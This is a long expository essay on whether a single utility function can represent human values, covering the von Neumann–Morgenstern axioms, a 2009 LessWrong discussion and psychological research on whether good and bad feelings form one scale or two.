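# Can one number represent human values? Utility functions, context, and separate scales for good and bad

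## What a utility function is, and the case against using one for human values

A utility function is a rule that assigns one real number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers more. Economists use utility functions to model what people buy and which risks they take, and decision theorists use them to work out what a consistent person would choose. In moral philosophy, "utility" has an older meaning, the happiness or welfare that an action produces, and people still confuse the two. AI researchers also use utility functions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several common methods for training AI systems, all based on the assumption that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

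Critics doubt that a utility function can represent human values. One argument combines the observation that what people want changes with their circumstances and a claim from psychology that people register good and bad through two partly separate systems whose outputs don't simply cancel. If both points hold, a single number for each outcome leaves something out. How much that matters depends on what the number is used for, and the mathematical theory uses it for a narrower purpose than most people expect.

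### From preferences to numbers

The theory starts by comparing outcomes in pairs. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook on artificial intelligence, bases these comparisons on weak preference. A person weakly prefers A to B if A is at least as desirable to her as B. If she also weakly prefers B to A, she is indifferent between them. Otherwise, she strictly prefers A. A ranking orders every outcome this way, with ties where she is indifferent. The definitions also allow pairs in which neither outcome is at least as desirable to her as the other, and a ranking can't order such a pair.

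It is easy to assign numbers to a ranking of a finite list of outcomes. Suppose Ana prefers a week at the sea to a weekend in the city, and prefers the weekend to staying at home. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 1000, 2 and 1. Such numbers are called ordinal because only their order has meaning. They don't show how strongly Ana prefers the city to home, or what she would risk to get to the sea.

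An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, carries more information. The two put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes, so it makes no sense to call 20 °C "twice as hot" as 10 °C. But ratios of differences are the same on both scales. A rise from 10 to 30 °C is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the same rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

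In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive interval-scale numbers from a person's preferences among gambles as well as sure things. A gamble, or lottery, is a list of outcomes and their probabilities, which add up to 1. Their theorem assumes four conditions, stated here in a standard modern form.

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Ana, offered the sea or the city, can always name the one she wants or say that either will do; she never has to answer that the two do not compare.
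2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B for her, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Since Ana prefers the sea to the city and the city to home, she prefers the sea to home.
3. Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Some chance of the sea, with home as the alternative, is worth the same to Ana as the city for certain.
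4. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when each is one branch of an otherwise identical lottery. Ana would rather toss a coin for the sea or home than toss a coin for the city or home.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions has a utility function u such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem also implies that if u represents her preferences in this way, so does any function v = a·u + b with a greater than zero, and no other function does. Changing a changes the unit and changing b moves the zero, as with temperature scales.

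To show the method with three outcomes, we assign 1 to Ana's best outcome, the sea, and 0 to her worst, home. We then offer her a choice between the city for certain and a lottery that gives her the sea with probability p and home otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is 0.9 and the city when p is 0.5. Suppose she is indifferent between them when p is 0.7. The city must then have the same utility as the lottery, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If we multiply every utility by 50 and subtract 20, the sea becomes 30, the city 15 and home −20. Home's utility is now negative, although Ana dislikes home no more than before. The gap between city and home is still 7/3 of the gap between sea and city, and every choice Ana makes among lotteries stays the same.

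Utility numbers link a person's preferences about one gamble to their preferences about another. *Pinpointing Utility*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, gives the example of someone who is indifferent between a sandwich and a 1 in 500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale. The same person is indifferent between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun in place of the usual rain. If the sandwich is worth one unit more than an ordinary day, the whale-day is worth 500 units more and the sunny day 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A certain sunny day must therefore be worth the same as a 1 in 150 chance of being a whale, a comparison the person may never have thought about.

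The essay allows only one other use of the numbers, which is to average them over probabilities and compare the results. It is an error to read meaning into the sign or size of a utility, or to compare one person's utilities with another's. The essay gives the example of someone in hell who must choose among several horrors. The least bad gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so the decision has the same form as choosing lunch. On this view, decision theory needs no separate concept of awfulness. Anyone who thinks good and bad differ in kind will find that conclusion suspicious, but it accurately describes what the theorem provides, which is an ordering of lotteries with no natural zero.

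A utility scale can have a zero that separates good from bad. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of course notes on decision theory, uses a different framework, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that assigns utilities to propositions, or possible states of the world. The notes set the zero at the utility of something that is bound to be true, such as that it will either rain or not rain tomorrow. What a person wants lies above zero and what she wants to avoid lies below it, but both are on the same scale.

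Another limit is that the theorem gives a utility to each outcome as a whole. It does not justify scoring the parts of an outcome and adding the scores, which is how people usually try to write their values down. *Pinpointing Utility* allows that a sunny day and a sandwich together may be worth the sum of their separate values, but this is true only if the person's preferences work that way, which the axioms do not guarantee.

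The theorem also provides no evidence that real people satisfy the axioms. It shows only that if someone's preferences satisfy them, such numbers exist. *Pinpointing Utility* openly bases its case for the axioms on people's feeling that their preferences ought to be consistent, which is one more intuition to weigh against the others. Where the axioms conflict with someone's actual preferences, it leaves a question open: "Are we ironing out garbage inconsistencies, or losing valuable information?"

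### Utility that people feel and utility that guides choice

For most of its history, "utility" referred to pleasure and pain rather than to a summary of choices among gambles. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism in the late eighteenth century, proposed to judge an act by adding up the pleasures it produces and subtracting the pains. This works only if pleasure and pain can be measured in the same unit, with pain as a negative quantity. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a single continuous curve. The area under the curve would measure the person's happiness over any stretch of time.

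Economists later stopped trying to measure feeling and used rankings of what people choose instead. Von Neumann and Morgenstern brought back numbers whose differences are meaningful, but these measured preferences among gambles and had no necessary connection with Edgeworth's curve. In the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues named the two notions decision utility, the value an option has in guiding a choice, and experienced utility, how good or bad an outcome feels when someone lives through it.

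Decision utility and experienced utility can differ. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children and a soldier who chooses a painful death to save comrades. Each picks the option with the higher decision utility but, apparently, the lower experienced utility. Bentham and his successor John Stuart Mill had little reason to distinguish the two, since both had some sympathy for the view that people are motivated only by their own pleasure and pain. Few philosophers now hold that view, and without it, a discovery about feelings is not automatically a discovery about choices. This difference matters throughout the dispute over whether one number can represent human values.

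The course notes also argue directly that decision utility has to be a single quantity. A person may act from bodily cravings, moral commitments, terror, love or her image of who she wants to be, and each motive could have its own utility function. But when she faces a decision, she must make one choice. She cannot choose one act on moral grounds and another on emotional grounds, so the motives must somehow be weighed against each other. Even if psychologists found 23 distinct factors inhibiting and reinforcing one another, the notes would model the whole network with one function and leave the details to psychology.

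This is a good argument that something in the person settles each choice, but a weaker one that a ranking does. Picking an option from one menu does not commit a person to ranking every option they might ever meet, or to picking the same way tomorrow. The notes also acknowledge that the numerical precision of utility functions is an idealisation.

### An attempt to write one down

In 2009 a LessWrong contributor with the username taw started a thread called "Post Your Utility Function". Much of the forum's writing on ethics and economics assumed that people have well-defined utility functions, and taw had tried to find one by listing goals and giving each a point value. To check the values, taw took two goals at a time, X and Y, and imagined having X and trading it for Y, then having Y and trading it for X. Very often taw would refuse both trades, and offering several Xs for one Y, or the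 reverse, usually did not help. Taw could compare similar goals fairly well, but mostly could not compare goals from different areas of life at all.

taw settled on some vague numbers anyway and came back to them two months later. Some areas had gone very well and others had gone nowhere, and the only clear result was that the numbers had been completely wrong. One possible conclusion, taw wrote, was that utility functions are a very bad match for human preferences. The thread invited anyone who had done better to share the result. As one participant remarked, remarkably few people did. Lauren (often wrong), Multicore and colleagues, in *Utility Functions*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, cite the thread as a sign that even people with a strong interest in the concept struggle to work out their own function.

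This is thin evidence, since it comes from one person considering imagined swaps, with a two-month gap. The method also differed from the von Neumann–Morgenstern one, because taw scored separate goals and never asked about gambles over whole outcomes. A commenter made a related complaint that people in the thread were trying to build utility by adding up small pieces, when a utility function takes the entire state of the world as its input. *How to determine your utility function*, a later LessWrong post, shows how natural this additive habit is. It proposes a utility function that adds happiness, fun and freedom of choice and subtracts disease, pain and sadness.

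The double "no" is more interesting, and it has more than one possible explanation. Indifference is unlikely, because an indifferent person should accept as soon as someone improves the offer. Another commenter noted that people tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same thing. If X and Y are close in value, whichever one a person already holds would then seem worth keeping, and the double "no" would be an effect of the starting point. But in that case three Xs should be enough to make someone give up one Y, and taw usually found that they were not (though it is hard to know what three of the same life goal would be). The remaining possibility is that taw did not rank the two goals at all, not even as equal, so that completeness, the first of the four axioms, failed.

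### pjeby's argument

A commenter called pjeby, who taught and wrote about self-help, agreed with taw's suspicion, replying that human utility functions are "relative, contextual, and include semi-independent positive-negative axes" and that one number cannot model all that. pjeby returned to the theme in other discussions on the site. The combined argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People have two evaluation systems. One responds to what is good and drives approach; the other responds to what is bad and drives avoidance.
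2. Both systems can be active at the same time. At extreme levels one shuts the other down, but outside the extremes the activity of one is only weakly related to the activity of the other.
3. People do not net the two outputs. Someone who sees both strong attraction and strong danger in an option feels conflict, which is a different state from neutrality or indifference.
4. The ranking of two options also changes with context: with the reference point, the other options available, the way someone describes them, and the state the person is in.
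5. Therefore a single number for each outcome loses something that matters about human values.

An invented example shows how the first three premises work together. Ben can stay in and tidy a drawer, which neither attracts nor repels him, or go to a party where he will see an old friend he misses and a former partner he dreads. If the party scores 8 for good and 8 for bad, and the drawer scores 0 for each, subtracting bad from good gives zero for both. A model that keeps only this difference gives the two options the same value, even though Ben feels very differently about them and will lie awake over the party.

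pjeby argued for two systems partly on evolutionary grounds, saying that separate mechanisms for avoiding bad things and approaching good ones are easier to evolve than one mechanism that weighs pros against cons, and that a way to settle conflicts between them can come later. This is only a plausible account of how two systems could have arisen. The rest of pjeby's case relied on psychological research into affective synchrony, the degree to which good and bad moods rise and fall together in the same person. Psychologists disagree about how separate good and bad feelings are. *The Affect System*, a review article, places the separation at early stages of processing and argues that physical limits push behaviour towards a single good–bad organisation. *The Relation Between Positive and Negative Affect Becomes More Negative*, by Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues, argues that good and bad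 feelings are relatively independent but become more opposed when something personally relevant happens.

The argument depends most on the premise about netting, because a single number would still work if the brain always subtracted one input from the other first. Lauren (often wrong) and colleagues make the same claim in their wiki entry, writing that people seem to calculate reward and loss separately and that adding the two does not predict behaviour accurately. This claim is empirical and could be false. If researchers can measure an option's reward and loss separately, and the difference predicts what people choose, then the objection fails for choice, though it may still apply to feeling.

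In comments, pjeby proposes a more radical version, in which negative and positive evaluation do different jobs. Negative evaluation removes an option from consideration, much as a chess program discards lines of play without following them up. It often does this because the option would make the person look bad, and the person may hardly notice. Positive evaluation picks options to explore further. Since the two systems run partly independently, a forbidden act can stay attractive after negative evaluation has ruled it out, which is how pjeby explains temptation. If this were right, subtracting bad from good would be the wrong model, because negative evaluation would delete an option rather than lower its score. But pjeby supported the idea mostly by appealing to everyday experience and to work with students.

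The premise about context is independent of the others, since two separate scales could both be stable and a single scale could shift from hour to hour. The course notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give an example of a shift. Amartya, offered a small, a medium or a large slice of cake, takes the medium one. Offered only the small and the medium, he takes the small. No fixed numbers for the three slices can produce both choices, because the first requires medium to score above small and the second requires the opposite. Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, argue that systematic changes like this refute the assumption that each option has its own fixed utility. The course notes reject this conclusion because Amartya may care about not taking the biggest slice on offer, and if the description of the outcome includes that fact, one function covers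 both choices.

The best-known reply in the 2009 thread came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded LessWrong. Yudkowsky allowed that utility functions might describe people badly, but asked how anyone could help a person who has none. A helper needs some standard for what counts as better. Another participant answered that helping requires only preferences with some internal consistency, and that completeness and transitivity might be enough. But over a finite list of outcomes, complete and transitive preferences amount to a ranking, and any such ranking has an ordinal utility function. This approach does without continuity, independence and the interval scale, but it still assigns one number to each outcome. Someone who wants to avoid even that has to deny completeness, as pjeby later did in describing human preferences as only partly ordered.

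### Four meanings of "adequately represent"

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting the number to do different things. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts utility functions into descriptive, empirical, prescriptive and operational ones. A slightly different division is more useful for the dispute over human values. We can ask separately whether one number per outcome is adequate to describe what a person feels, to predict what she will choose, or to guide her toward what she ought to choose. We can also ask whether it does any of these simply enough to be worth using.

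It is easy to overlook whether a utility function is simple, because a clever enough defender can always produce one that fits. One commenter's recipe assigns 1 to whatever the person is about to do and 0 to everything else. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, another LessWrong post, grants that an insanely complex function could in principle capture a person's preferences, but asks which model is the most useful and which brings in the fewest misleading assumptions. *Fake Utility Functions* argues that we should no more expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function than to compress a large computer file into 10 bits. This objection applies only to simple functions. Lauren (often wrong) and colleagues think utility functions work badly for individuals but can still be useful for people in groups, as in economics.

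Each premise of pjeby's argument can count against a utility function for one of these purposes but not for another. If good and bad feeling are often active together, one number cannot describe Ben's evening at the party, but it may still predict well whether Ben goes. If people do not subtract the bad from the good, a model that subtracts will predict badly, but some other rule might still turn the two measures into one ranking. And if Amartya's choice of cake depends on what else is on the plate, a fixed score for each slice will not predict it. Whether fixed scores also fail as guidance is harder to judge, since the change in Amartya's choice could be a mistake that Amartya would want to correct, or it could be good manners. A function that takes the manners into account will fit Amartya's choices, but it needs a longer description of every slice.

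## Are good and bad feelings one dimension or two?

pjeby's first two premises, about two evaluation systems that can both be active at once, are claims about psychology, and psychologists have disputed them almost since their field began. On the bipolar model, good and bad feeling are opposite ends of one scale, so anyone who moves towards one end moves away from the other. On the bivariate model, they are two scales that can vary separately.

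The dispute is hard to follow because "independent" can mean three things. Good and bad feelings might be uncorrelated, so that the level of one doesn't help predict the level of the other. They might come from separate mechanisms. Or they might be able to occur together. A house's heater and air conditioner are separate machines, but the thermostat never runs both at once, so their use over a year is negatively correlated. Feelings that can occur together can also be negatively correlated, as in a woman who is usually happy, occasionally sad, and both on the day her daughter leaves home.

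The correlation between good and bad feelings also depends on whether we compare people's totals over time or their feelings at a single moment. A person with intense moods may report a lot of happiness and a lot of sadness over a month, while a calm person reports little of either. Across people like these, the monthly totals rise together even if nobody feels both at once.

The terminology is confusing. Moore and Martin (2022) list ambivalence, poignancy, nostalgia and affective synchrony among the names researchers give to simultaneous positive and negative emotion. But pjeby uses "affective synchrony" to mean a correlation, which doesn't measure how often someone has mixed feelings.

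### The evaluative space model

The best-known two-dimensional theory is the evaluative space model, which the psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson published in 1994. In this model, one component responds to what is nourishing or attractive, and another responds to threat. Each has its own activation function, which turns the amount of good or bad in a situation into the strength of a response.

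The two functions have different shapes. As an invented example, suppose the positive response is 1 + g and the negative response is 2b, where g and b are the amounts of good and bad a person detects. When the person detects neither, the responses are 1 and 0, so the person leans slightly towards approach. Cacioppo and Berntson call this the positivity offset, and it would explain why animals explore unfamiliar places that seem harmless. When the person detects three units of each, the responses are 4 and 6, so the person leans towards avoidance. The response to bad grows faster than the response to good, which is called the negativity bias. This bias makes evolutionary sense if missing a meal is less harmful than failing to notice a predator.

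The model then combines the two responses into one tendency to approach or avoid. So someone can accept the whole model and still think a single number describes the tendency to act. Whether the two responses combine by simple subtraction is a question about how people choose.

Changes in the two responses can go together in several ways. Take Ben's party again, with the old friend and the former partner:

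- Reciprocal activation: Ben hears that the former partner wants to make peace. His dread falls and his eagerness rises.
- Uncoupled activation: the friend cancels. His eagerness falls and his dread stays where it was.
- Coactivation: the party turns out to be a dinner for four, so he will talk to both of them all evening. Eagerness and dread both rise.
- Coinhibition: the host moves the party to a hall with 500 guests, and both fall.

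A bipolar model allows only the first kind of change, but that kind should also be common under the evaluative space model. Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, explain that if the system evolved to guide behaviour, coactivation should be unpleasant, unstable and often brief, and feelings should drift back towards one side. A negative correlation in daily life therefore fits both models. Observing someone feeling good and bad at the same time could distinguish them.

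Some of the evidence for separate mechanisms comes from animals. Larsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats that tasted a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine alternated rapidly between vigorous facial movements of liking and disgust. In older experiments, rats in a runway that held both food and the threat of a shock went back and forth before committing. In people, researchers have linked the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, to negative feeling, and a dopamine pathway to positive feeling. These findings make two mechanisms plausible, but two mechanisms need not produce two feelings at once, just as a heater and an air conditioner don't make a room hot and cold at once.

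### The case for a single scale

The main bipolar theory is the circumplex model, which the psychologist James Russell proposed in 1980. It places every feeling on a circle with two axes. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and activation runs from low to high. Excitement and serenity are both pleasant, but excitement is high in activation and serenity is low. When researchers estimate positions on the circle from people's ratings, happy and sad are about 170 degrees apart, almost exactly opposite.

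In 1999 Russell and James Carroll made the theory more precise by defining bipolarity as mutual exclusion, meaning that a person who is at all happy is not sad, and vice versa. Suppose someone's mood on five occasions is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a single scale. Under this definition, her happiness ratings are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and her sadness ratings are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between them is only −0.56, even though they all come from one scale and she made no errors. A plot of one set of ratings against the other forms an L instead of a straight line.

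Errors in the ratings weaken the correlation further. If random error makes up 30% of the variation in each set of ratings, −0.56 shrinks to about −0.39. There are also systematic errors. For example, some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks, which raises their scores for both happiness and sadness. *In What Sense are Positive and Negative Affect Independent?*, a reply in a debate among affect researchers, argues that anyone interpreting these correlations must first allow for both kinds of error. It also reports that both sides agree that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are strongly negatively correlated.

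The wording of the scales can also make people appear to feel happy and sad at once. Carroll and Russell gave people a seven-point scale from "not happy" to "happy" and asked them to label the five points between. Everyone gave the lowest of the five a negative label such as "sad", and most people put neutral near the middle. If people read a sadness scale the same way, someone who feels neither happy nor sad will mark the middle of both scales and appear to be moderately happy and moderately sad. Carroll and Russell therefore first asked people whether they felt happy, and asked how happy only if they said yes. They did the same for sadness. Only 11% then reported feeling both.

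Good and bad feelings can also seem independent because of misleading names. A widely used questionnaire measures "positive affect" and "negative affect", and scores on the two are only weakly correlated. But both sets of items describe activated states, such as excitement for the positive items and distress for the negative ones. If v is valence and a is activation, the positive score is roughly a + v and the negative score is roughly a − v. When v and a vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between the two scores is zero, even though v is a single bipolar scale. This also explains an experiment in which imagining a lottery win raised the positive score and left the negative score unchanged. If v and a each rise by 1, the positive score rises by 2 and the negative score stays the same.

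Russell and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett conceded that reactions to a thing, such as a rat's reaction to the runway or a voter's opinion of a policy, can be positive and negative at once. They denied only that a person's overall emotional state can be happy and sad at the same time. This concession matters a lot for human values, because values are mostly about things. Ben's evaluation of the party could really be mixed even if his mood at any moment sits at one point on one scale.

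### Feeling happy and sad together

Larsen and colleagues used Carroll and Russell's own strict questions to test what remained of the bipolar theory. They surveyed people on three occasions likely to stir both good and bad feelings. The first was a showing of *Life Is Beautiful*, a film in which a father in a concentration camp uses comedy to hide the danger from his son. The others were the day students moved out of their dormitories and the day they graduated. The three studies had 177, 192 and 115 respondents with usable answers. The comparison groups were different people who answered on the way into the cinema or on an ordinary day.

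| Occasion | Felt both, comparison group | Felt both, on the occasion | Average happiness | Average sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the film (ratings 0–5) | 10% | 44% | 2.91 → 2.20 | 0.28 → 2.14 |
| Moving out (ratings 0–7) | 16% | 54% | 4.17 → 4.05 | 0.81 → 2.65 |
| Graduation (ratings 0–7) | 20% | 50% | 4.27 → 5.08 | 0.83 → 2.07 |

The averages happen to illustrate three of the model's modes. People leaving the film were sadder and less happy than people going in. Compared with students on an ordinary day, students moving out were sadder but about as happy, and graduates were both happier and sadder.

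People did not report other pairs of opposites, such as calm and tense, more often on the special occasions, as they would have if they were simply agreeing with every question or answering at random. After moving out, fewer people reported feeling both relaxed and stressed. Asking directly about mixed feelings gave a weaker result. Ratings of "bittersweet" were higher at graduation but hardly differed on moving-out day. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the students at that university may not have known the word well.

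The percentages count anyone who said yes to both good and bad feelings, however faint. The occasions were also chosen to produce mixed feelings, and even then about half the people did not report them. But if good and bad feelings could never occur together, every report of both would be a mistake, and such mistakes would have to be about four times as common after a film as before it.

Many experiments have since produced the same effect. Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett (2015), in *Eliciting mixed emotions*, combined 63 of them, with 7,157 participants. On average, films, music, pictures and similar methods raised mixed feelings by 0.77 standard deviations, with similar results for happiness with sadness, disgust with amusement and several other pairs. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.53, which is still a moderate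 effect. Experimenters can therefore produce mixed feelings fairly reliably, but these experiments don't measure how often such feelings arise in ordinary life.

Some philosophers reply that a person in this state has two simple feelings about two different things, as when a graduate is happy about the degree and sad about leaving friends. Music is a useful test because a listener can't easily divide it into a happy part and a sad part. Berrios and colleagues cite experiments in which pieces with a fast tempo, which usually sounds happy, and a minor key, which usually sounds sad, produced more happiness and sadness together than pieces whose tempo and key suggested the same emotion.

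### Could mixed feelings be rapid alternation?

Someone who says yes to "happy" and then yes to "sad" might have changed mood between the questions. The psychologist Jack Brehm argued that people consciously experience only one emotion at a time, and that apparent mixtures are single emotions in quick succession. Most measures can't rule this out. A common one takes the lower of two ratings, so happiness of 4 and sadness of 2 give a mixed-feeling score of 2 whether the feelings overlapped or alternated.

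A better method gives people two buttons, one to hold down when they feel good and the other when they feel bad. The time they spend holding both buttons measures mixed feeling. Berrios and colleagues classed eight of their 63 experiments as using a simultaneous measure of this kind, but the effects ranged from 0.14 to 2.39 standard deviations, too wide a range to support a firm conclusion. Even this method depends on people noticing each change in feeling and pressing or releasing the buttons in time.

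People can also draw their feelings. Fotheringham, Herman and colleagues (2021), in *Using Visual Representations to Demonstrate Complexity in Mixed Emotional Development Across Childhood*, describe a graph on which people draw a line for each emotion, with time along the bottom and intensity up the side. Earlier studies with adults found four patterns: one emotion replaces the other, one falls as the other rises, both persist with one always stronger, or both follow almost the same path. Fotheringham and colleagues told 211 children aged four to ten a story about moving house, and the older children drew more overlap than the younger ones. But the children were drawing what they thought the character would feel, so this is evidence about how people come to understand mixed feelings rather than how they experience them.

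Berrios and colleagues leave the question open, and the evaluative space model can accept either answer, since it allows that fast alternation may keep both systems active. Alternation would give the bipolar side only limited support in the dispute about single numbers. Suppose Ben's mood at the party swings between +8 and −8 every few seconds. Edgeworth's imagined hedonimeter could record this as one jagged curve, so a single scale would describe every instant. But the total over the evening would be zero, the same as if he had felt neutral throughout.

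### Affective synchrony in daily life

The other half of pjeby's second premise, that pleasure and pain are unrelated except at extremes, is about correlation. Its wording closely follows *Affective Synchrony*, by Rafaeli, Rogers and Revelle (2007). They ran five diary studies, in which 26 to 96 students rated their moods every three waking hours for five days to two weeks. For each student, they estimated whether two kinds of mood rose and fell together (synchrony), moved in opposite directions (de-synchrony) or were unconnected (asynchrony).

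The average connection between good and bad moods was close to zero in all five studies, with slopes between −0.17 and 0.01. But people differed a great deal. In one study the correlation was −0.81 for one student and 0.47 for another. These differences lasted in the three studies that compared one week with another, where students' scores correlated at 0.65, 0.39 and 0.43 between weeks. An average near zero therefore doesn't mean that most people are near zero, since some students' good and bad moods were clearly opposed and others' tended to rise together.

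The part about extremes also has some support. Rafaeli and colleagues cite two early diary studies in which positive and negative feelings were largely independent at low and moderate intensity but strongly opposed at high intensity. In one, people rated their feelings at emotional moments over six weeks. Russell and Carroll could object that this study added together ratings of emotions with different levels of activation and used the kind of scale that people misread.

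A more basic problem with using this research to support pjeby's claim is that Rafaeli and colleagues measured energy and tension rather than good and bad feelings. The first three studies used words such as "lively", "sleepy", "tense" and "calm". The last two added more emotional words, but the scales still measured energy and tension. A runner before a race can be full of energy and very tense without feeling good and bad in equal measure. If energy is roughly activation plus pleasantness, and tension is activation minus pleasantness, the arithmetic of a + v and a − v applies again, and a zero correlation is no evidence about whether pleasantness is one scale.

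That arithmetic may be too simple because it assumes only one kind of activation. Wilt, Funkhouser and Revelle (2011), in *The dynamic relationships of affective synchrony to perceptions of situations*, cite a study that tested this assumption. If energy and tension shared one kind of activation, they should be positively correlated once the effect of pleasantness is removed, but the study found no correlation. Energy and tension may therefore be two separate systems, in which case pleasantness is separate from both and needs its own test.

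Wilt and colleagues carried out that test. They texted people six times a day for two weeks, asking them to rate their energy, tension, pleasant feeling and unpleasant feeling from 1 to 6. The first study analysed 42 students, and the second analysed 40 students and other adults. Energy and tension were related much as before, with average slopes of −0.26 and −0.10 in the two studies and wide differences between people. Pleasant and unpleasant feeling were more opposed. When a typical person's unpleasant feeling rose by one point, their pleasant feeling fell by 0.64 points in the first study and 0.27 in the second.

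People also differed less from one another. In the first study, the slope between pleasant and unpleasant feeling was negative for everyone. In the second, it was above zero for only five people, and only slightly above zero for four of those five. So for at least 77 of the 82 people, good and bad feeling did not rise together. The smaller slope in the second study is hard to interpret because the pleasant words ("happy" and "strong") and the unpleasant ones ("irritable" and "upset") aren't exact opposites.

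pjeby's claim is therefore wrong as a general statement about pleasure and pain. It describes the average for energy and tension, and even there it hides large differences between people. For pleasant and unpleasant feeling the typical relation is an inverse one, though it is loose enough that one rating doesn't fix the other.

### When feelings become more opposed

The relation between good and bad feelings also changes within a person. Alex Zautra, a psychologist who studied stress, argued that tracking good and bad separately gives people more information about their surroundings but takes mental effort. He argued that people under stress simplify, and the two move towards one scale. Zautra's group found that preparing to give a speech and having trouble with other people both made positive and negative feelings more opposed.

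Dejonckheere and colleagues extended this idea from stress to anything a person cares about. They followed 101 first-year psychology students in Belgium for nine days, during which the students learned their first exam results. The results mattered because Belgian universities admit almost everyone and do much of their selection afterwards, and these students had passed only 56% of their subjects on average. A phone app prompted the students to report their feelings ten times a day, and they responded 91% of the time. The correlation between positive and negative feelings became more negative as the results approached and less negative afterwards. The shift was clearest for feelings about the exams, and it depended partly on how important the students thought the results were.

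Dejonckheere and colleagues explain this with a theory of goals by the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier. On this theory, feelings depend on how well a person is progressing toward their goals. A person is doing either well or badly at any one goal, so good and bad feelings about it are opposites. But people have many goals, and someone whose marriage is going well and whose career is going badly has reasons for both feelings. When one goal becomes more important than the rest, the person's feelings depend mainly on progress toward that goal, so good and bad feelings become opposites again.

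This seems to conflict with what happened at graduation, an important event that made mixed feelings more common. The theory of goals suggests an explanation. Exam results concern one goal and are either good or bad news. Graduation completes one goal but damages another, since students get their degree and lose the company of their friends. If this is right, whether an event causes mixed feelings depends on how many important goals it affects and whether it affects them in the same direction, not only on its importance. Part of the apparent independence of good and bad feeling would then come from adding up several bipolar scales, one for each goal.

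### Both patterns in the brain

Brain imaging might show whether one scale or two underlies all this. Mattek, Burr and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI*, point out that most imaging studies choose one of the two models in advance and so can't test it against the other. They showed people 72 faces, sentences and scenes that were positive, negative, ambiguous or neutral, and analysed the scans of 26 participants. They then looked for brain areas whose activity followed each of four patterns. In simplified form, the patterns predict these levels of activity:

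| Item | Valence | Positivity | Negativity | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The valence column is the positivity column minus the negativity column. An area that follows valence responds the same way to ambiguous and neutral items, just as a single score gives Ben's party and the drawer the same value. An area that follows positivity or negativity responds differently to the two kinds of item.

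Mattek and colleagues found that using all four patterns was the best way to examine the data. Activity along the fusiform gyrus, a strip on the underside of the brain, changed gradually with valence, as a bipolar scale would predict. Within the amygdala, one part followed negativity and another followed arousal. The brain therefore seems to carry both a combined signal for valence and a separate one for negativity. The amygdala also isn't only a centre for bad feeling, though the older evidence for separate mechanisms could suggest that it is. The study was small, and viewers may have been unable to interpret the ambiguous faces, rather than being both pleased and upset by them. Each scan also took 2.5 seconds, long enough to blur together any quick alternation between good and bad feelings.

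### What "semi-independent" can mean

*Beyond the bipolar* (Souders and Yu, 2025) reviews research on satisfaction and recommends measuring satisfaction and dissatisfaction separately when people are likely to be ambivalent. In its example, a customer's meal is excellent but arrives 45 minutes late. The customer might rate satisfaction with the food 9 out of 10 and dissatisfaction with the timing 8 out of 10, while a single overall rating would land near the middle and hide both. This is a good argument against a single overall score, but a weaker one against bipolar scales, because two bipolar ratings, one for food and one for timing, would keep all the information. Souders and Yu also rely on the questionnaire that measures activated feelings, where good and bad feelings can appear independent even if pleasantness is a single scale.

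"Semi-independent" is most defensible if it means that partly separate processes evaluate good and bad, and that the resulting feelings usually oppose each other but sometimes occur together. How strongly they oppose each other depends on the person and on what is at stake. This supports pjeby's first premise as a claim about mechanisms, but it supports the second only if we drop the claim that good and bad are normally unrelated.

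On this reading, a single number is often a reasonable summary of how someone feels. In Larsen and colleagues' comparison groups, 80 to 90% of people did not report feeling happy and sad at the same time. A single number loses the most information when an event, such as graduation or leaving home, serves one thing a person values and harms another.

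## Does pain subtract from pleasure when people choose?

Ben can look forward to the party and dread it at the same time, and still decide whether to go by weighing one feeling against the other, so mixed feelings alone don't show how people choose. The third premise of pjeby's argument denies that people net good against bad in this way. Lauren (often wrong) and colleagues make a version of this claim that experiments can test, that adding people's rewards and losses "does not predict their behavior accurately". Their wiki entry cites no experiment for this. It also concludes that people are "highly exploitable", meaning that someone could offer them a series of trades that they would accept one by one but that would leave them worse off.

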